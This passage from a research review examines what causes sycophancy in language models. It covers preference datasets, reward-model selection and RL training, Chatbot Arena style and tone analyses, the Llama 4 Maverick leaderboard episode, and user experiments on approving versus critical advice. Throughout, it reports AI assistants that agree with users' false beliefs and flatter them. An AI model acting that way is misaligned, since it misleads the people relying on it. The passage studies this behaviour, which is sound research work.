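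They also showed crowd workers each prompt with the sycophantic answer and the explained correction, and asked which answer was better. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 judgements. The workers mostly chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest level, the average worker chose the sycophantic answer in over 35% of cases. This level had so few misconceptions that it is unclear whether the reward model really did worse than people.

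Taking the majority vote of the five workers reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. If each worker independently had a 35% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 24% of the time. Voting helps less when most of the workers fall for the same clever argument.

This experiment is mainly about persuasion. The workers were judging someone else's belief and were not allowed to look anything up. Sharma and colleagues chose these conditions to test how well people can supervise a model on subjects they do not know. A worker who has never thought about the colour of the sun has to decide which paragraph sounds more convincing, much like the evaluators in the reading task of Wen and colleagues. Some workers may have shared the user's misconception, so the confirmation heuristic could have played a part, but nobody asked them what they believed beforehand.

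### What selection and training did to sycophancy

A reward model that sometimes scores a false answer too highly may still improve an assistant overall. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model in two ways to study what happens when a policy is optimised for high scores. The reward model had been trained on human judgements of helpfulness, including some of the data in the regression, and on AI judgements of harmlessness.

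For best-of-N sampling, the researchers drew 32 answers to each test prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. They then used the reward model to pick the best answer from random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 32. Larger subsets apply more optimisation pressure, meaning they select more strongly for high-scoring answers. The researchers also measured sycophancy at intervals while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, and did the same for an older assistant with a different reward model, trained partly on the same human data.

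| Method | Feedback sycophancy | Answer sycophancy | Mimicry sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2's reward model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2's reward model | Rose | Little change | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning, older reward model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose every time, possibly because comments on a poem or an argument are harder to call true or false than a trivia answer. The regression suggests that annotators reward both truth and agreement, so agreement may influence their choices more when truth is hard to judge.

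The other two forms fell under best-of-N, which is harder to reconcile with a simple account in which human preferences make assistants sycophantic. In an online summary, also called *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the researchers call this result surprising. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ in several ways that could explain why mimicry fell with one and rose with the other. Best-of-N chooses among answers that a fixed model already gives to the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself using a different mix of prompts, and whatever the model learns from them carries over to the test. The starting models also differed. Sharma and colleagues left this interaction for future work. Whether optimisation enlarges a small bias in the scores is partly a mathematical question.

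Sycophancy can fall even when the reward model penalises it less than it could. To check for this, the researchers compared the ordinary reward model with a "non-sycophantic" version, which was the same model with an extra exchange placed before each conversation. In this exchange, the user asked for accurate and honest answers regardless of the user's own opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N sampling with the "non-sycophantic" version consistently produced less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary one.

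The reward model could therefore distinguish the less sycophantic answers to some extent, but scored them lower unless the user had asked for honesty. This resembles an annotator who tries to choose what the user would want. If the reward model had been unable to tell true answers from false ones, adding a request for honesty should have made little difference. The result does not show where the deference came from, since a reward model starts out as a language model and may have acquired some of it in pretraining.

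In a harsher test with the misconceptions, the researchers instructed the helpful-only model to give sycophantic answers, drew 4,096 for each misconception, and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. They compared the results with those of an imaginary "oracle" that always picks a truthful answer if there is one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected with the reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the oracle.

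For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user, so even the oracle failed. For roughly another half, at least one answer was truthful, but Claude 2's reward model scored a different answer highest. Sampling with the reward model still reduced sycophancy overall, though less than sampling with the non-sycophantic version and much less than sampling with the oracle.

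The oracle sets a very high standard, because it needs only one correction among thousands of answers, however badly written. The sampled model was trying to deceive, so a stray correction may well have been clumsy or confused, which could be some reason for a reward model that also rewards clarity not to select it. Claude 2 classified answers as truthful only if they clearly refuted the misconception, and as sycophantic otherwise. Vague or hedged replies counted as sycophantic, so the gap of 50 percentage points includes some answers that were merely unclear as well as those that endorsed a falsehood.

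Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, giving biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes at the first measurement. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, probably also contribute. Internet text contains many conversations in which people agree with each other, and the example answers may have been agreeable too.

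Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, which did not happen. But the reward model could have failed to remove sycophancy that came from elsewhere. One could test this by training the same starting model twice, once with the ordinary reward model and once with the non-sycophantic version, and comparing the resulting assistants. They made this comparison for best-of-N sampling but not for reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how much of Claude 2's sycophancy came from its reward model.

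## Three preference datasets checked for whether the user was right

Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's annotators favoured answers in line with the user's beliefs, but their analysis did not separate true beliefs from false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Himaghna Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, looks for inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that needs correction. The researchers graded three datasets of human choices for this, then measured two other possible sources of sycophancy that do not depend on annotators.

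### How the grader scores agreement

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did the main grading. It picks out the claims in the user's message and gives each claim one of seven validity labels:

- Valid: accurate and well supported, such as that the Earth orbits the sun.
- Partially valid: true up to a point but missing important context, such as that cutting all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet.
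- Invalid: refuted by evidence, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.
- Unsupported: testable but without good evidence, such as that turmeric cures arthritis.
- Contested: experts disagree and there is evidence on both sides, such as that remote work is more productive.
- Religious or value-based: a matter of faith or moral outlook that evidence cannot settle.
- Unverifiable: a personal experience that nobody else can confirm, such as that the user's boss yelled at them today.

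The grader then places the answer on a seven-step agreeability scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). For the user who is sure that antibiotics will shorten her cold, a reply explaining that antibiotics do not act on viruses would be a strong challenge, and one telling her she is right would be explicit validation. A reply that only drafts her message to the doctor would be omission or implicit validation.

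Fixed rules combine the two labels to flag an answer for inappropriate agreement if it accepts a claim that needed correcting, and for inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid claim. Sympathy alone does not trigger a flag, so the scale is more directly relevant to the confirmation heuristic than to the affect heuristic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues twice checked the grader's flag for inappropriate agreement against human judgement. First, three of them labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements, and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers (92.0%). In all 24 mismatches, it flagged an answer that most of the researchers considered acceptable, and these made up about 15% of its flags. In the second check, five people with experience of interpreting rules for AI behaviour labelled 99 other examples, and the grader matched 92 of their agreed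 labels (92.9%).

Both percentages describe a yes-or-no decision about a single answer, but the main results depend on which of two answers scores higher on the scale. The evidence for that comparison is weaker. When two other models graded many of the same pairs, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (first answer more agreeable, second more agreeable, or equal) on only 54–61% of them. Random grading errors pull a measured preference towards zero, so annotators may have favoured agreement somewhat more than the figures suggest.

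### Small margins and many ties

The three datasets are Anthropic's hh-rlhf, the votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built Community Alignment, the newest of the three, and describe the process in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. By Zhang and colleagues' count, 115 people produced the comparisons in hh-rlhf.

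Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models everyday questions in English and found that four ordinary answers from the same model usually included none that reflected traditional values. Annotators who would have preferred such an answer could not choose one. For the Community Alignment dataset, they therefore instructed a model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values, and annotators picked the best of four.

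Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded examples. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into three pairs, comparing the chosen answer with each of the others. Their main measure, the win–loss margin, is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable. The last column below excludes ties.

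| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

All three margins are positive, and they stayed so with the other two graders. HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties; when the two answers differed in agreeability, people in both datasets picked the more agreeable one equally often. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36, and the preference in Community Alignment corresponds to about 0.1.

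These shares do not isolate the effect of agreement. Unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, the margins do not control for other differences between the answers. The more agreeable answer may also have been more accurate or more complete. This is a particular concern for Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models, one of which may be better.

The researchers also report that annotators in Community Alignment chose an answer that was more agreeable than all three others only 5.3% of the time. This number is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the choices included such an answer. If about a fifth of them did, random picks would have produced the same result.

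### When the user was wrong

The margins for the inappropriate-agreement flag are much smaller, at +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as further evidence that people don't generally reward flattery.

But the margins shrink largely because there are more ties. The grader flagged both answers or neither in 80–87% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the only flagged answer in 8.8% of pairs and rejected it in 6.4%, so it won about 58% of the time when only one answer was flagged. It won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF annotators favoured unwarranted agreement almost as much as agreement in general, which suggests that they barely distinguished between the two. However, the grader also flags some acceptable answers, so some of these wins may have been deserved.

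People also disliked being wrongly corrected. When only one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair strongly challenged a valid claim, it lost about 74% of the time, compared with about 60% in the other two datasets. Annotators were right to reject these answers, but if most corrections in a dataset are unjustified, a reward model may learn to give low scores to corrections in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about agreement. Even when annotators favor it for the right reason, their choices can teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded.

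The researchers also calculated margins for each combination of validity and subject.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

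The margins for valid factual claims are unsurprising, since a good annotator should prefer an answer that accepts a true statement. Invalid moral or interpersonal claims had the largest margin in the table, +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. If half of these pairs were ties, as in Chatbot Arena overall, the more agreeable answer won about 73% of the rest. Someone who describes a quarrel with a relative unfairly might well vote for the answer that takes their side.

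This category is also one of the hardest to grade. The scheme labels claims that rest on values separately, so an invalid moral claim should contain something that evidence can refute, but a language model decided which claims did. The sample may also have been little more than 100 comparisons, the cutoff for reporting a category, and a margin based on 100 could be off by about 13 points in either direction. With so many combinations of validity and subject, a few are likely to look extreme by chance. The contrast between +23.4 and −2.3 is a good reason to study these claims further, but the size of the difference could change with more data.

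The margin also varied with the user's openness to feedback. The grader labelled openness as low when users were defensive, treated the matter as settled or signalled that they wanted validation. In Chatbot Arena, when the user's claim was valid, the margin was +21.8 points for users with low openness and +13.4 for users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism were wrong, it was −3.5, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The confirmation heuristic would produce this pattern, because people who are sure of a belief have more reason to resist a correction. But in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer still had an advantage when users who invited criticism were wrong (+6.7 and +4.1 points).

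### What might explain the differences between datasets

Voters on Chatbot Arena probably held most of the opinions they typed, whereas Anthropic's paid annotators may have invented some of theirs and so cared less about being told a claim was wrong. This could explain why the margins for invalid moral claims differ so much between the two datasets, although the margins for most other claims are similar.

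Annotators for Community Alignment worked under closer supervision. Zhang and colleagues trained them, tested their attention, and audited the explanations they wrote for 44% of the comparisons. Having to justify a choice may make people less willing to reward an answer just because it agrees with them. Some of the opening prompts also came from the researchers, so the annotators had no personal stake in those prompts.

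However, the answers themselves could account for part of the gap. Four answers that differ in values may differ little in how much they agree with the user, and almost 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment were ties. Ties alone cannot explain why the more agreeable answer won only 52% of the remaining pairs, but if the answers in those pairs differed only slightly in how agreeable they were, annotators may have overlooked the difference or cared more about the differences in values.

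Language does not seem to explain the small margin. About two-thirds of Community Alignment is in languages other than English, but the margin in the English part was even smaller (+0.7 points). The results for American annotators were mixed and do not show that they consistently resisted unwarranted agreement. They favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, based on only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices. For contested claims that users made about themselves, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points.

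Three of the researchers, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that has the best results. To compare annotation methods more fairly, researchers could give people the same prompts and answers but different instructions. They could start with Community Alignment, since at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Also asking the annotators what they believed would let researchers separate an annotator's opinion from the one in the prompt.

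### Comfort and hedging in preferred answers

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a broader definition of sycophancy to preference data. The definition uses sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. An answer is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much. It can do so by validating the user's feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear advice, or accepting the user's framing of a situation.

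Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to check preferred and rejected answers for these three features. They used 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM) and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The percentages below show the share of answers with each feature.

| Feature | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
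| Validates feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear advice | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences for validation and indirectness are small but statistically significant, while the difference for framing is not significant. Accepting the user's framing is the closest of the three features to inappropriate agreement, so these results do not indicate that people rewarded answers for leaving doubtful assumptions unchallenged. The results fit the affect heuristic a little better, since comforting language is pleasant to read.

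That interpretation has its own problems. Cheng and colleagues did not judge whether comfort was appropriate in each case, and it often is when someone asks for advice about a breakup or a family conflict. Longer answers have more room for sympathy, so a preference for length could produce the same difference. UltraFeedback consists of judgements by an AI model, so the advice results do not reflect only human preferences.

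Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 language models with people who had answered requests for advice online. On average, the models validated the user's feelings in 72% of their replies, and the people did so in 22%. That gap of 50 percentage points is much larger than the five-point difference between preferred and rejected answers. If annotators' choices are the main cause of the gap, either training must greatly amplify the effect of those choices, or the answers annotators chose from must already have been far more validating than a person's would be.

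### From the labels to a trained model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined which answers people chose but did not train a reward model on those labels. Their results therefore do not show how much such a model would reward agreement.

A small preference for agreeable answers can still have a large effect. Most pairs in the datasets are tied in agreeability and give a reward model no information about how to value agreement, so what it learns about agreement depends on the pairs that differ. A 59% preference in those pairs is easy to detect across thousands of comparisons. A policy trained with that reward model can then produce more agreement than either answer in the original pairs contained. But if agreeable answers won because they were more accurate, a good reward model could learn to reward accuracy and ignore agreement.

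The margins are also averages, so a developer who trains on a particular mixture of data may get a different result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking separate groups of claims before training and giving more weight to cases where the user needed correcting. They did not test whether this would make a model less sycophantic.

### Rubrics, user profiles and earlier training

Even without human comparisons, an AI judge can reward agreement if its rubric prioritises the wrong qualities. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still included an instruction to favour answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For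 comparison, each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that prioritised its opposite.

The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric. Training made an answer more probable if the judge scored it above the average for the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for the suppressed rubrics. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 at the end, when it was still growing. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values.

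A model trained with a neutral judge reached 37.89%, so most of the models' inappropriate agreement did not depend on these rubrics. The researchers had also searched for values that would increase sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiments show that a badly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but they don't measure how often developers write such rubrics.

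In the second test, the researchers varied the information that finished models received about the user. They used a language model to help write 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to endorse a doubtful claim, then gave the messages to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to details that fitted the message.

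*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) studied the same problem with nine models and five sets of test questions. It found that the effect of personal information on a model's independence of judgement depends on the model's role.

No annotator's choice changed between the tests with and without a profile, so human preferences cannot directly account for the increase. They could still have contributed earlier, by training models to adapt to the user. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the profiles were artificial and unusually informative, and the messages exploited the same person's traits. We cannot rank the sources by comparing 2.95 and 6.97 with the margins for human choices, because those two numbers are changes in how often a model agrees inappropriately, while the margins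 describe which of two existing answers people preferred.

A third possible source is the training that models receive before anyone compares their answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. They tested each model for abandoning correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and social sycophancy, which gave them nine comparisons.

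On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. The largest later increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

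This is strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic without learning from human comparisons, but weaker evidence that human comparisons are harmless. Lambert describes a lack of open human preference data, so the preference data for these three models probably came largely from AI systems. Training the same model on human choices with and without the pairs that reward unwarranted agreement would settle the matter, but neither Yang and colleagues nor the Meta researchers did this.

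## Whether people choose cheerful and agreeable answers

*ELEPHANT* found slightly more comforting language in preferred answers than in rejected ones, but comforting answers are often also longer and more likely to agree with the user. To learn which of these qualities people respond to, researchers have to separate their effects, either statistically in a large set of votes or by experiment.

### Tone in the votes on Chatbot Arena

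LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score for each model instead of each answer. A model can therefore climb the ranking by giving better answers or by giving answers that merely look better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding features of the answers' style to the formula:

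P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, and each difference in style z has a weight γ, as in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. For length, the researchers divide the difference between the answers by their combined length, so twenty extra tokens count as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The other features were the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the most influence. When the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

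*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assign the chatbot's side to one of five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. The table shows the weights with all the features and without length and formatting.

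| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

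Voters only slightly favoured cheerful answers. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit difference in very positive tone raised the more positive answer's chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%, while a one-unit difference in the length feature raised the longer answer's chance to about 56%. Emoji had almost no effect of their own.

Some of the apparent appeal of cheerfulness also came from length and formatting. Controlling for those features reduced the weight of a very positive tone by about a third and the penalty for a neutral tone by almost half.

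Simple win rates make tone look much more important, but they don't account for which models wrote the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues began their analysis because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone.

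The regression deals with that problem by giving each model its own score, but it cannot account for differences between one model's answers. A model may sound enthusiastic when it can answer a question and curt when it has to refuse or point out a mistake. Voters who reject the curt answers may be reacting to the refusal or correction rather than the tone. The examples LMArena published for each tone show how easily tone and content get mixed up. In the negative example, the chatbot scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a puzzle about a girl named Sally, then wrongly gives her seven sisters instead of one. An annotator could reject this answer for its tone or its error. The very negative example is a blunt but correct reply to a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

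Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these users had jokingly asked the chatbot to insult them and so wanted a sarcastic reply. A general liking for pleasant text would not produce this result, although people can enjoy insults they have asked for.

Both teams acknowledge that their analyses are observational. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. Statistical control may therefore credit style with an advantage that came from better content, or remove an advantage that a model earned by including useful detail. They hoped to run randomised trials in which voters would see answers that differed only in length or formatting. A similar trial that varied only tone would show whether cheerfulness itself wins votes.

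### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in the same month. Willison's *llama 4* reproduces the announcement, in which Meta's head of generative AI said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, notes that this score put the experimental version in second place. The model Meta released to the public was a different one.

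LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its policies and added the public version to the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the public version came 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that customised models were not explicitly forbidden at the time, and Meta had labelled its entry "experimental".

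The difference between second and 32nd place suggests that a developer can gain a lot of votes by tuning a model for them. It is less clear what the voters liked. According to The Decoder, the experimental version's answers in the published contests were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. If Chen and colleagues' estimated weights apply here, length probably helped much more than emoticons. The experimental version fell in their ranking when they controlled for style and tone together, so the drop does not show how much of its advantage came from tone. The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers.

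This was not Meta's only attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists more than a dozen unreleased Meta models that competed on Chatbot Arena under code names such as "kronus" and "polus". A developer who enters many variants and publishes the best one's score is applying a kind of best-of-N selection to whole models. Even if the variants are equally good, one will look best by chance.

### Agreement and warmth in advice about conflicts

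Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the Arena analyses because the researchers decide which answer each person sees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*), by most of the *ELEPHANT* team, reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants received advice about a conflict with someone else, and the advice either approved of what they had done or criticised it.

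The researchers tested tone in an experiment with 804 people. Each participant read one of four stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants did not know the forum's verdict. They imagined being the writer, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other person in the story.

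In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o wrote the approving replies. For the critical ones, they had it rewrite its text to follow the arguments of the top Reddit comment while keeping its own style. GPT-4o then rewrote both kinds in the tone of a close friend, keeping the content but adding phrases like "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". Each story had four replies, and each participant saw only one of them.

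In the second experiment, the researchers reused the more neutral replies but told some of the 801 participants that a person had written them. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The model had a hidden instruction to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

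Participants answered one question about the quality of the response and one about how likely they were to use the model for similar questions. They also rated how well ten qualities, such as capable, consistent, truthful and considerate, described the adviser. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for trust in its performance and another for trust in its morals. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points approval added compared with criticism.

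| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

Participants gave approving replies better ratings on every measure. They rated replies separately rather than choosing between two, but their ratings allow a rough comparison with preference data. The confidence interval for quality in the live chats (0.27 to 0.66) implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating from the approving group would be higher than one from the critical group about 59% of the time.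 The more agreeable answer had about the same advantage in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena.

Tone mattered much less. After correcting for the number of tests, Cheng and colleagues found that friendlier wording had no significant effect on quality, willingness to return, or participants' belief that they were in the right. Lee told the Associated Press that delivering the same content more neutrally "made no difference".

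The one exception was trust in the model's morals, where the effect of approval depended on the tone. In the preprint's uncorrected results, friendly wording raised this trust by 0.41 points, apparently for the critical replies but not for the approving ones. A friendly tone may therefore make criticism a little easier to accept, which would be useful for an assistant that has to correct people.

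The experiment could have missed a small preference for friendliness like the one in the Arena votes, so "no difference" is slightly too strong a conclusion about quality ratings. The estimated effect of approval had a margin of error of about a third of a point, and the estimate for tone was probably about as uncertain. The experiment also compared GPT-4o's usual style, which is fairly polite, with a more intimate one. It did not include a cold or rude reply, whereas the largest penalty in the Arena regression was for negative answers.

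### Whether approval works through belief or feeling

These results count against the simplest version of the affect heuristic, in which people reward an answer for its pleasant wording. They do not rule out the heuristic itself, because people enjoy being told they behaved well even when the wording is dry, and that feeling could raise every other rating.

The confirmation heuristic is another possible explanation. Participants who already thought they were in the right may have found the approving reply more accurate. Participants' written comments described the approving model as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical model, so participants apparently did not think they were choosing flattery over the truth. The most direct test of this explanation would be to compare ratings by what participants believed before they read the advice, but Cheng and colleagues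 did not publish that comparison.

In the second experiment, participants also rated the quality of identical advice 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. This belief did not significantly change how much the advice influenced their own view of the conflict. People can thus rate an answer lower and be just as persuaded by it, so ratings may not be a reliable measure of an answer's influence.

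The experiments have a more serious limitation as evidence that people like sycophancy, because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral condition, an advantage for approval over criticism could mean that people like approval, dislike criticism, or both.

The criticism in the live chats may also have been unfair. Nobody had judged these conflicts beforehand, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they had good reason to give the critical model a low rating, because it had instructions to treat whatever they had done as unjustified. This problem is smaller in the experiments with the Reddit stories, where at least the forum agreed with the criticism, and approval had a larger advantage there.

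### More sycophancy in decisions about money

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, seem to have found the opposite. They recruited 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund. In others, they estimated a tax bill, decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or chose how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. Twenty-four of the 30 decisions could affect how much money someone received.

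Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision either without help or after chatting with a model for two and a half to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot had instructions to be friendly and concise. A more sycophantic version had one more instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Each participant used both versions for at least three decisions, without being told which was which. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

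The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all favoured the user's leaning, though about two-thirds favoured it less than the ordinary version did.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it had been on five-point scales. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. One of these choices took effect for a random 1% of participants, so everyone had a small incentive to answer truthfully.

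| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less on all three measures. The differences are tiny, and the difference in wanting the same chatbot again is not significant at the 5% level. But with about 10,000 chats, even a tenth-of-a-point preference for extra sycophancy would have been easy to detect. Participants cared considerably more about which model they were using.

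The ordinary chatbot reduced errors in tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic version seemed to help less. The sycophantic version made people more certain of their decisions, but they rated it as less useful, which suggests that they did not judge a chat by how sure it made them feel. They may have missed some of the information that the sycophantic version replaced with extra support.

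Despite its sycophancy, the ordinary chatbot moved the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect. People evidently use the information in an answer that is biased in their favour, so a user who prefers such an answer may benefit from it.

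### How far the two experiments conflict

The experiments compared different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A personal conflict, real or imagined | 30 mostly financial decisions |
| What depended on the decision | No money, but people's view of their own behaviour | Usually money |
| Versions compared | Approval and criticism | Some support and more support |
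| Versions each person saw | One | Both, several times |
| Main measures | Ratings of quality and of willingness to return | Ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, and a choice of chatbot |
| Result | People rated approval higher | People rated more support slightly lower |

Conlon and Schwardmann's interpretation of their result is roughly that people could prefer mild support to criticism and still gain nothing from stronger support. They write that existing models may already be about as validating as users want, and that the result does not show a dislike of sycophancy as such. A chatbot that told people their leaning was foolish might have received poor ratings in their experiment too.

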